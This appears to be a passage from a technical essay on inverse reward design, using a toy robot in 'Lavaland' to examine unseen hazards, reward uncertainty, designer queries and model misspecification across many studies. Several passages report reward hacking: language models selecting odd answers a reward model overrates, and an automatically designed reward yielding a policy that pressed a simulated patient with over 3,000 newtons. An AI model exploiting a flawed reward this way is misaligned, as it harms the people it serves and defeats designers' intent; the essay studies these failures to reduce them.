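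Learned features may not register lava as new, because training a network only to separate dirt, grass and target can remove the differences that would distinguish lava. If the network produces the same activations for lava as for dirt, x_new is zero even when the camera images look very different. The three-label classifier is the extreme case, because it can only output one of the known terrains.

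The recent evidence comes mostly from language models. Many of them learn from a reward model, a network trained to score answers the way people would. A common way to use a reward model is to have the language model write many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. The more answers it writes, the more likely it is that the one kept is an odd answer that the reward model overrates.

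Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this problem by training a second network to predict the reward model's activations on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, and they subtract the error from the score:

cautious score = score − λ × (size of the prediction error)²

The parameter λ sets how strongly the method penalises unfamiliarity. The test used school-level maths problems and a small Llama model that wrote up to 512 answers to each. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, whereas with the penalty it was still 81.1% at 512.

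They also tried predicting the output of an untrained, random network instead of the reward model's activations. At 512 answers, the best accuracy was 74.9% with the random network and 81.0% with the reward model's features. In this case, at least, the learned features kept unusual answers distinct enough to be useful.

The results were weaker on a set of quite different reasoning tasks that the second network had not been trained on. With 512 answers to choose from, the reward model alone chose a correct one 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, and using the penalty alone, which meant choosing the most typical answer, raised it to 22.1%. The reward model's scores were so misleading here that including them made the results worse. Yu and colleagues were also dealing with plentiful wrong answers, not a rare hazard like lava.

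Their penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, whereas Rob's uncertainty depends on which weights the evidence leaves open. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes something closer to Rob's calculation, a posterior over the last layer of a reward model, which is a linear reward on learned features. With a normal prior, uncertainty in this kind of posterior shrinks in directions where the training answers differed and stays at the prior's level where they never did. The paper's own method instead lets the weights vary by the same distance in every direction, so it treats a direction with thousands of training examples the same as one with none.

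The most common way to measure reward uncertainty is with an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same answer and the spread of their scores indicates the uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues' analysis suggests that this spread can miss a new hazard such as lava. If training pushes the unused weights of every model towards zero, the models will give lava similar scores because they all put almost no weight on its new features.

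*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods, including an ensemble that should be less prone to this. Its members share one network's features, and training pulls each member towards its own starting weights instead of towards zero. If the starting weights are random, the members should keep disagreeing in directions the data didn't cover. However, the paper found that the size of the underlying network and its initial training affected performance most. It concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, especially starting with networks already tuned to model rewards.

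### Hazards that leave no trace

Suppose some of the lava has cooled on top, and the crust produces exactly the same measurements as dirt. A crusted cell is then worth +0.1 under every candidate that gives dirt +0.1. Rob is as uncertain about the crust as he is about dirt, so he cannot avoid one without avoiding the other.

Rob could lower his estimate of the value of all dirt to allow for the risk. If one dirt-like cell in 10,000 hides lava with a weight of −1,000, the average value of a dirt-like cell falls from +0.1 to about zero. But he cannot learn that figure from training maps without lava, and knowing it would not help him find the dangerous cell. He would need another sensor for that, or a person who knows where the lava is.

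## Asking the designer and adding missing features

If Rob could ask Alice about lava, she could tell him in a few seconds that it is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to "be key to addressing misspecified objectives". Several later methods help a robot choose good questions, but nearly all of them require data that already involves the relevant feature, and Rob's training data contains no lava.

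### What an answer is worth

A question takes up Alice's time, so Rob should ask only if the answer is likely to improve his choice by enough. In the detour example, the short route totals −4 plus the weight of lava, and the long route totals −9. If Rob's prior has a mean of 0 and he maximises expected reward, he crosses. Suppose he can first ask Alice for lava's exact weight. If it is above −5, he crosses as he would have anyway, and he has gained nothing by asking. If it is below −5, he goes around and saves the difference:

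value of asking = E[ max(0, −5 − w_lava) ]

For a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, this comes to

σ × f(5/σ) − 5 × F(−5/σ)

Here f is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and F is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The value is 0.42 with a standard deviation of 5 and 5.73 with a standard deviation of 20. If Rob would otherwise have gone around, the answer helps when lava turns out to be better than −5, and the calculation is the same with the routes swapped.

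| Prior for lava's weight | What Rob does without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | crosses | under 0.0001 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 5 | crosses | 0.42 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 20 | crosses | 5.73 |
| Normal, mean −6, standard deviation 5 | goes around | 1.53 |
| Normal, mean −20, standard deviation 5 | goes around | 0.002 |
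| Uniform between −5 and +5 | crosses | 0 |
| 99.8% chance of −1, 0.2% chance of −1,000 | crosses | 1.99 |

If the penalty for asking a question equals the penalty for crossing one extra dirt cell, Rob asks under three of these seven priors. Under three others, he drives onto the lava without asking. Under the prior with a mean of −20, he avoids the lava without asking, but he would also avoid a pot of gold without asking. The prior therefore determines both whether Rob asks and which way he goes, and a badly chosen prior can make him go the wrong way without asking.

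Two things make questions more attractive than they appear in the table. Rob can reuse an answer, so if he expects ten maps like this one, the 0.42 becomes 4.2. Alice also doesn't need to give a number. If she points to the better route, Rob benefits as much on this map as if she had told him the exact weight, although he learns only whether lava's weight is above or below −5.

A robot that plans for the worst case needs a separate rule for when to ask, because its planning rule can assign no value to a useful question. A cautious Rob takes the long route and is sure of −9. If he asks, the worst answer is that lava is terrible, and he still gets −9. By his own rule the question is worth nothing, so any penalty for asking will stop him. If he plans his route cautiously but values questions by their average benefit, an answer is worth 5.4 with a standard deviation of 5, because without it he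 would always take the long route.

### Choosing between imperfect rewards

Mindermann and colleagues break the writing of a reward function into a series of small questions. In each one, Alice picks whichever of a few reward functions works best in the training environment. The inference is the same as before, except that the normalizer Z(w) now sums over only those few functions, which takes far less computation.

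They explain the benefit with an assistant that books flights. Alice likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She begins by penalising only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. Nothing has reminded her about overnight flights, and the assistant books one the next time it shops.

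Ordinary inverse reward design cannot prevent this, because Alice's final reward function shows only that the $7 flight was the best one available. So in the active version, Alice chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to an overnight flight for $6, and the other to a daytime flight for $8. Alice wants neither flight, but she picks the function that leads to the daytime one, which shows that she minds flying overnight more than paying $2 extra.

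The same approach helps with the earlier training map that contained lava. After Alice wrote a proxy that led to path A, Rob assigned a 57% probability to a lava weight of −10 and 43% to a weight of 0. Suppose he now offers her only two proxies, one leading to path B (2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells) and one leading to path C (6 dirt cells and 1 lava cell). If she picks B, his probability for −10 rises to 92%. If she picks C, he can be almost certain that the weight is 0.

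To find good questions, Mindermann and colleagues calculate how much Rob can expect to learn from each:

information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | true reward) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how uncertain Rob is about what Alice will say. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if he knew the true reward, because people answer inconsistently when the options are about equally good. The choice between B and C has an information gain of about 0.73 bits, out of a possible 1.

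If the map has no lava, the gain is zero. Two proxies that differ only in lava's weight produce the same path, so in the designer model Alice picks between them at random. Rob's uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if he knew exactly how she felt about lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a robot might avoid it by designing new environments to ask about.

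The problem did not arise in their experiments, because every feature was present in training. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, a robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid containing 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid, and the features were its distances from the objects. A simulated designer answered 20 questions, and the experimenters then measured regret in 100 new environments. Small questions chosen at random beat full inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and questions chosen for information gain did much better than random ones.

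They also tried questions in which Alice sets one to three weights herself while the others stay fixed, as if she were moving sliders. The inference used her answers to recover the reward with interaction terms mentioned earlier. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident of rewards that did badly in new environments. Rob would not have discovered his error by asking more of these questions.

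### Asking about new environments

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) take up the idea of changing the environment. The robot looks for difficult situations while the designer is still at work, rather than leaving her to find failures by trial and error. It samples possible environments, estimates how much a new reward function written for each would reduce its uncertainty, and shows her the most informative one.

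In the test task, a simulated robot car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway. Its reward had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from obstacles. He and Dragan compared their method with picking environments at random and with picking the hardest ones, where other cars and traffic cones started closest to the robot car. With simulated designers, their method produced lower regret than either alternative.

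They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The study used three methods, three random seeds and four rounds of revision, for 36 reward designs in all. Because the true reward was unknown, the experimenters counted violations of seven rules, such as speeding, hitting a cone or leaving the road. Rewards designed with the robot's suggestions led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In several of them, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found these cases.

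None of this tested an unseen hazard, because every environment had two other cars and two cones, and only their starting positions changed. The deployment environments put the other cars closer to the robot car. He and Dragan note that their method works best when the development environments cover every scenario the robot will meet later. In Alice's case, a program that generates maps of dirt and grass will never produce one with lava. If she had thought to include lava in the program, she would probably have thought to penalise it too.

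He and Dragan mention driving data as a possible source of environments, and such recordings could contain hazards that nobody thought of. But rare hazards are hard to find this way. For each suggestion, their robot considers 64 randomly drawn candidate environments. If one recorded scene in 10,000 contains the hazard, the chance that at least one candidate contains it is about 0.6% per suggestion, or 5.6% over nine suggestions. Even when a candidate does contain the hazard, the robot needs a feature or raw measurement that registers it.

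The designer may also realise during this process that a feature is missing. If she adds one, He and Dragan say the robot should go back to every proxy she has written so far, work out how much of the new feature each proxy's path contained, and recalculate the posterior from the beginning with the longer list of weights. They don't report an experiment on this step.

If Alice writes proxies for nine maps without lava, then sees lava on the tenth and adds a counter for it, only the tenth map gives Rob any evidence about lava.

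If an old map had contained lava that no feature counted, the recalculation would turn that map into evidence about lava, which could help or mislead Rob. A proxy that happened to lead around the lava would be slight evidence that Alice wants to avoid it. If a proxy led across the lava and Alice did not notice, Rob would conclude that she did not mind.

### Learning from environments already met

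Liampas introduces new features into the questions by drawing the environments from real use. The robot stores the environments it encounters until it has a batch, asks questions about them, and carries the updated probabilities over to the next batch. The person answers each question separately for each environment, because a reward function can work well in one and badly in another.

One experiment tested this method with unfamiliar features. A simulated person answered two questions for each of six batches of five environments. In each new batch, some features that had been zero in all earlier batches became nonzero. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 inferences (one inference is one question answered for one environment), compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

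The result is encouraging, but the timing is strange. Each batch involves ten inferences, so the fourth batch ends at 40 inferences. The features in the last two batches had not yet appeared, and the robot should have had no evidence about them. This may be because the method chooses from a finite set of candidate reward functions. Suppose Rob has a list of 1,000 randomly generated candidates, and only one fits what he knows about dirt and grass. He will also adopt that candidate's lava weight, although he has never seen lava. If the true reward is on the list, as it can be in a simulation, he will be right. Outside a simulation, the lava weight he adopts would be arbitrary.

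The questions used environments the robot had already visited. These did contain the new features, so Alice's answers could give information about them. But if lava is on the first map of a batch of five, Rob has to get past it, and any on the next four maps, before he asks anything. Liampas relies on cautious planning to keep the robot safe in the meantime. Early in the experiment, the cautious robot's rewards had about half the variance of the ordinary robot's, which is little protection if the first mistake is fatal.

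### When a correction does not fit

So far, someone has had to give Rob the missing feature. A robot can sometimes detect that it lacks a feature when a person does something its existing features cannot explain. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have a robot arm carry a cup over a laptop until a person pushes the arm away. The robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so it cannot account for the push.

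The robot detects a missing feature by estimating β, which here measures how well its features explain the person's behaviour. Suppose Rob has features only for dirt and grass, and knows that dirt costs 1 per cell. He sets off on the short route, and Alice steers him onto the long one. By his calculation, she has swapped a route worth −4 for one worth −9. She would do this less than 1% of the time if β were 1, and half the time if β were 0. A low β fits her correction much better, so he concludes that his features are missing something.

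When β falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating its weights and asks the person to teach it a feature. The person gives feature traces, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach distance from the laptop, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away. Every earlier point on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace of 39 points, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and uses the original push to adjust that weight.

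Bobu and colleagues tested three tasks on a real robot arm, each with one relevant feature missing. Their method learned rewards closer to the true ones than those a neural network learned from full demonstrations, although the demonstrations contained more data. They also asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. These features were worse than an expert's, but much closer to the expert's than to random ones.

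The participants knew which features to teach, so the study did not show whether people can identify a missing feature for themselves. In a longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people also teach every feature from scratch before the robot learns any reward. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

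The method works well for lava only if Alice is nearby to push Rob away as he heads for it. In that case, it could even give him the lava detector she forgot to build. Without her push, his estimate of β stays high, because his training data contains no lava and his features explain it perfectly, so he keeps driving with full confidence in those features.

### Features that vary between demonstrations

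Merker and colleagues look for gaps without waiting for a correction. For the coffee-carrying robot described earlier, they measure the variance of each feature across demonstrations and compare it with the variance from simulated demonstrators who do or don't care about that feature. If the real variance looks more like that of the demonstrators who don't care, the robot marks the feature as poorly taught. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as a nearby apple, so the robot doesn't ask about them. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

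One study tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. Participants gave better corrective demonstrations, by one measure, when the robot named the missing feature. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got slightly worse when the robot just asked for more demonstrations (−0.018) or first showed what it had learned (−0.016). The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detector.

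The improvement came largely from the robot giving more weight to the feature it had asked about when it learned from the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the explained demonstrations also made the reward slightly worse (−0.017). With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Participants also interpreted the request in opposite ways. When the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some moved the arm as far away as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before.

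In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two movements and asks which one they prefer. It also builds a new prior from the diagnosis. For features the person taught well, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For poorly taught features, it discards what it learned and starts with a flat prior. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, it concentrates the prior near zero. The most informative questions are then mostly about the poorly taught features, because the robot is most uncertain about those.

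In simulation, the new prior beat standard preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and the largest gain was 30.8%. In a user study with 12 people, the learned reward improved with either the new prior or an explanation of what to focus on, and it improved most with both. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The experimenters again gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

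In longer simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. People who focus on a single feature don't show the robot how to balance it against the others. Similarly, if Rob asks Alice to consider only lava, he may learn that she hates it without learning how many extra dirt cells she would accept to avoid it.

### Lava and the variance test

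Suppose Alice gives Rob five demonstrations on maps without lava. The grass counts are 0, 3, 1, 4 and 0, so he suspects that she wasn't paying attention to grass. The lava counts are all 0, as they would be if she had carefully avoided lava on maps full of it. Because the method treats low variance as a sign of careful teaching, Rob would take these zeros as evidence that she was paying attention to lava.

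In their earlier paper, Merker and colleagues recognise that a feature may stay constant because the training setup never exercises it. But their detector has no separate category for constant features. How it classifies lava depends on the simulations it uses for comparison. If the simulated maps contain lava, only careful demonstrators consistently have counts near zero, so Rob classifies lava as well taught. If the maps contain none, careful and careless demonstrators both have counts of zero, and the comparison gives him no evidence either way. Merker and colleagues used a fixed set of objects in all their experiments and suggest testing situations where objects appear and disappear.

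The mistake carries over to the later method. If Rob classifies lava as well taught, he keeps his belief about it from the demonstrations, which is essentially his prior. He may still be uncertain enough to ask about lava, if some of the movements he can show Alice cross it. But if he also tells her to focus on another feature, such as grass, Merker and colleagues have him assume that she ignores everything else. If Alice then rejects a route because it crosses lava, Rob will think she rejected it because of the grass.

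### What should prompt the first question

Corrections that do not fit and features that vary too much show up in data Rob already has, but lava does not. He can find this gap only by comparing his current environment with the one he trained in. Inverse reward design makes this comparison possible because it takes the training environment as an input, whereas demonstrations record only what the person did, not what else they could have done.

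In the detour example, the short route has 5 fewer dirt cells and 1 more lava cell than the long one. Rob can check whether any combination of the differences between training paths would produce this difference. On training maps without lava, every difference between paths has a lava count of zero, so no combination will. Rob therefore cannot tell from his training evidence which route is better, and he should ask the designer before choosing.

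This test does not use the prior for lava's weight, so Rob would ask even if his prior were so narrow that he thought the answer was worth almost nothing. It also works when his two sensors disagree about lava, because no training path produced that combination of readings. With raw measurements, he would need a threshold for how large the new part of an observation must be before he asks, since no two patches of dirt look exactly alike. He would still miss a hazard that looks exactly like dirt.

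Lava that did appear in training is harder to deal with. If every sensible path stayed well away from it, the evidence may rule out a weight of +10 without distinguishing −10 from 0. The comparison would not prompt Rob to ask about the lava, so he would have to decide by estimating the value of asking, which depends on his prior.

Rob's question to Alice must include the lava. If he asks her to choose between reward functions for the old training map, he will learn nothing about lava from her answer, so he should show her the map in front of him and ask which route she prefers. He can then treat this map as another training environment. He also has to make the comparison for his whole planned route before he sets off, so that he is still on dirt while he waits for her reply.

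## Errors about the designer and the training environment

Rob can compare his current map with the training maps to decide when to ask, but only if he knows what the training maps contained. Inverse reward design assumes he knows this, as well as how reliably Alice chooses a reward function and which ones she could have written. If Rob is wrong about any of these, he may draw conclusions about lava from a proxy that Alice wrote without thinking about lava.

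Hadfield-Menell gave Filan two ways to understand the training environment. The first is the set of maps on which Alice ran the robot while adjusting the reward, which the developers have by definition. The second is the world she pictured, which Rob has to estimate, as an employee has to work out what situation a manager had in mind when giving an instruction.

Even with the first meaning, the records may be poor. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars and found that only one fully described its reward function, the weight it gave to later rewards, the conditions that ended a run and the length of a time step.

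### Mistaking what the maps contained

Suppose Alice tested only on dirt and grass, and her proxy gives lava a weight of 0 because she never thought about it. Rob wrongly believes that she also tested on the map from the detour example, where crossing one lava cell saves 5 dirt cells. Her proxy would have sent him over the lava on that map, so he concludes that she approved of crossing it.

Suppose β is 1, equally many proxies lead to each route, and Rob starts with a probability of one third for each of the lava weights −10, 0 and +10. Alice would write a proxy that leads over the lava with probability 0.7% if the weight is −10, 99.3% if it is 0, and almost 100% if it is +10. Seeing such a proxy therefore lowers Rob's probability for −10 from 33% to 0.3%. Planning for the worst no longer protects him reliably, because 100 samples have only a 28% chance of including −10, and he drives over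 the lava if they don't include it.

The effect depends on which map he imagines. If he imagines the earlier map with paths A, B and C, his probability for −10 rises to 57%, because even a proxy with no lava penalty would have produced a route around the lava on that map.

Now suppose Rob makes the opposite mistake and believes that the training maps had no grass. Alice gave grass a weight of −3 and tested it carefully, but Rob ignores that weight and keeps his prior for grass. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, he will prefer grass to dirt when he maximises expected reward. If he instead plans for the worst of 100 samples, he will assign each grass cell a reward of about −12.5. He will then cross as many as 50 extra dirt cells to avoid four grass cells, when Alice would want him to cross 12 at most.

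A cautious robot therefore wastes time if it forgets that the maps had grass, but wrongly believing that they had lava can be fatal. Rob can reduce this danger by allowing for doubt about the maps. If he still thinks, after reading the proxy, that there is a 5% chance the maps had no lava, he gives −10 a probability of about 2%, and 100 samples will include it 87% of the time.

### Why the designer chose those maps

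Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the model leaves out a potentially large piece of information. Designers don't choose their test environments at random, but tend to pick ones that communicate what they think is important. A fuller version of the inference would have an extra factor:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(M | w) × P(w)

P(M | w) is the probability that a designer with true weights w would choose the training environment M. Inverse reward design treats it as constant. But if Alice puts grass on every map, that is some evidence that she cares about grass, whatever weight she gives it.

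Adding this factor could make Rob less careful about lava. Suppose he believes that designers include a terrain in their tests 80% of the time if its weight is −10 or +10, and 40% of the time if its weight is 0. When he learns that the tests had no lava, his probability that lava's weight is 0 rises from 33% to 60%. That would be reasonable if Alice had considered lava and decided it didn't matter. If she forgot that lava exists, its absence is no evidence about what she wants, so Rob would also need to model which terrains she had considered.

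### One proxy for each map

A designer with several maps usually has to find one set of weights that works on all of them, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior on one map often breaks it on another. Ratner and colleagues avoid this by letting the designer write a separate proxy for each map. Each proxy is paired with its map, so Rob doesn't have to guess which map Alice had in mind.

In Ratner and colleagues' two main experiments, 30 people tuned rewards for five gridworld maps, and 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average, writing a separate proxy for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing a single proxy for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Some of this improvement might have come from the Bayesian inference, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single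 proxy that people wrote for all the maps. This reduced its regret, but the separate proxies still did significantly better.

Separate proxies helped most when each map had three or four of the five terrain features. The two methods did about equally well when each map had two, which made the trade-offs easy, or all five, so designers had to consider everything at once anyway.

The method makes it easier for Alice to add a map with lava, because she can leave her other proxies alone, but it doesn't help her think of lava. The participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to reproduce it, so the experiments did not test whether people forget hazards. The method also assumes that, given the true reward, Alice's mistakes on one map are independent of her mistakes on the others.

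### The same omission on every map

Suppose Alice wants Rob to stay out of flower beds, which have a true weight of −10, but she mistakes them for decoration on her screen and never considers them. Each of her ten maps has a short route that crosses one flower bed cell and saves 5 dirt cells, and Rob takes this route under all ten of her proxies.

With β at 1, each proxy favours a weight of 0 over −10 by about 148 to 1. Together, the ten proxies favour it by about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. If Alice's errors were independent, she would almost never make the same one ten times, so Rob concludes that she doesn't mind flower beds. A lower β only delays this conclusion; with β at 0.1, he needs ten maps to reach odds of 148 to 1.

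Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model implicitly assumes something like independent errors. They leave systematic errors and experiments with human designers to future work.

Forgetting lava has a different effect. Since the maps contain none, greater trust in Alice makes Rob surer about grass but not about lava. The table returns to the example in which grass is equally likely to be −3 or −1.5 beforehand, and assumes an independent prior that gives lava a 50% chance of being worse than dirt:

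| β | Probability that grass is −3 | Probability that lava is worse than dirt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |

A single β cannot describe a designer who is careful about grass but overlooks flower beds. A separate β for each feature, which Merker and colleagues use for demonstrations, would fit her better, but Rob would still have to find out which features she overlooks.

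There is some evidence that designers' errors are systematic. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, although a learning agent maximises the total reward over many steps. This can go wrong with the values Alice has in mind in the harder versions of Lavaland, which are +0.1 for dirt and +1 for the target. If the task ends at the target, a robot with enough time can earn more by driving around on the dirt first.

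Booth and colleagues also found that experts overfit their rewards to the conditions in which they tuned them. Inverse reward design partly accounts for this because it treats a proxy reward as reliable only in its training environment.

Trial and error may even make the remaining errors more systematic, because it removes the errors designers notice and leaves the ones they tend to overlook. All eight self-driving teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had used trial and error, adjusting a linear reward by hand until the car's behaviour satisfied them.

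Automating reward design doesn't solve this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise rewards, often keeping whichever reward produces the best score. One resulting policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A robot that assumed this reward had worked well in training would conclude that force hardly matters.

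### Options the designer did not have

The normalizer compares Alice's proxy with the others she could have written, so Rob also needs to know what her options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because he hasn't noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes he considered both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging and high prices.

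Their main experiments used four 20-by-20 gridworlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and the robot used the demonstration to infer the weight of lava and the reward for each time step. The robot assumed a different set of possible paths. Regret here is the true reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the real set, so a negative number means that the mistake happened to help:

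| Paths the robot thought the person could choose | Could the person choose the best path? | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. But when the robot's set had both missing and extra paths and the person could not choose the best path, regret reached 24.7.

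In one such case, the person had two bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model of the person's options left out the worse path and wrongly included several shorter paths with less lava. The robot therefore inferred that the person liked both long journeys and lava.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. This ruled out a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had considered that path and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666.

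Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because that makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This advice could backfire when a lava penalty is missing. Suppose a training map does have lava on the short route, but Alice's software only lets her set penalties for dirt and grass. Every proxy she can write then sends Rob over the lava. If he knows this, lava's weight adds the same amount to every option and cancels, so his probability that the weight is −10 stays at 33%. If he thinks she could have penalised lava, he takes her proxy as approval of the lava route, and the probability falls to 0.3%, as it did when he imagined the map. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, although they note that proxy rewards also come from an implicit set of options.

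### Separating preferences from mistakes

Rob might try to learn what kinds of mistakes Alice makes instead of assuming a model of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that he can't do this from her behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. So even someone who knows exactly what a person would do in every state cannot rule out any reward.

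When theories fit the evidence equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this does not help, because some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are hardly more complicated than a description of it. One such explanation is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person wants only to perform exactly the actions they perform. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that a sensible explanation is more complicated than these is partly informal.

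A second problem, independent of that argument, is that reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same behaviour and is about equally simple. For example, someone who hates lava and plans well acts just like someone who loves lava and always chooses the option they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove how bad this can be in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper. Whatever policy the agent follows, some reward fits the person's behaviour and gives that policy a loss at least half as large as the largest possible for any policy under any reward. To see why, take the reward with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. If the agent's policy scores in the bottom half of that range, it loses at least half the gap. If it scores in the top half, it loses at least half the gap under the reversed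 reward, which fits the behaviour equally well.

The problem remains when the agent observes a written reward function, because writing one is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted their result from work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. In the exact version of inverse reward design, the likelihood depends on β and w only through their product. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a designer with β at 1 and a lava weight of −10 from one with β at −1 and every weight reversed, who tends to write the proxies that work worst.

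Inverse reward design excludes the second designer by assuming that β is positive. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that observation alone cannot establish it. Assuming a positive β is easy to accept, but it doesn't help Rob learn whether the designer cares about the flower beds. A designer who dislikes driving over them but always overlooks them writes the same proxies as one who doesn't care, however many maps there are. Rob's ignorance about lava is easier to fix. It would remain even if he knew exactly how Alice makes mistakes, but a single well-chosen map with lava could then supply the missing evidence.

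### Inferring a hidden reward with a wrong model

In an earlier example, Rob failed because none of his candidate rewards was right. He can also fail when the right reward is among them, if his model of Alice is inaccurate. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, argues that a wrong model is more dangerous for inferring something hidden, such as a reward, than for predicting something observable. The model may predict familiar data well and still get the hidden quantity wrong, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

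Steinhardt's first illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 when the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 when they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. Both lines fit their own data fairly well, but at x = 10 they predict about 10 and 44, while the true value is 100.

Another of his examples is closer to Rob's problem. An economist infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy, without knowing the temperature. People buy more cold drinks in hot weather, and the economist may attribute this to anything else in the data that varies with temperature. Alice's attention could mislead Rob in the same way. If the flower beds she overlooks are always near the edge of the map, he may conclude that she likes him to drive near the edge.

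Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in a model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The map with paths A, B and C suggests why. Changing lava's weight from −10 to −1,000 changes the probability of Alice's choice by less than 0.002 percentage points, so a tiny error in Rob's model of her could easily outweigh that difference. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of such errors.

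Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred value by how well it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. Rob's model of Alice should predict, for example, what she would write if the flower bed were in the middle of the map, or if someone pointed it out to her. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train a system to do this, because data for those situations usually don't exist. Rob could create some by showing Alice new maps, as He and Dragan do, but he would first have to suspect that the flower beds' position mattered.

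## Worlds with many unfamiliar features

Lavaland has only one unfamiliar terrain, which covers 5% of the test map, so Rob can usually drive around it. A real home may contain hundreds of things that the test warehouse lacked, and almost any useful plan will touch several of them. The choice of worst-case rule, which made no difference in the detour example, then strongly affects how much performance Rob loses by being cautious.

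### Crossing 25 new terrains

Suppose a plan crosses one cell each of 25 unfamiliar terrains. Rob has a feature for each terrain, and his prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The total reward of the 25 cells then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 × √25 = 10. As before, the lowest of 100 samples is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so for n new terrains

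worst case for the whole path ≈ −2.51 × 2 × √n

worst case taken per step ≈ −2.51 × 2 × n

| New terrains crossed | Expected total | Worst case, whole path | Worst case, per step | Same number of dirt cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −25 | −125 | −25 |
| 100 | 0 | −50 | −502 | −100 |

If Rob maximises expected reward, he treats all 25 terrains as harmless and would cross every one of them to avoid a single cell of dirt.

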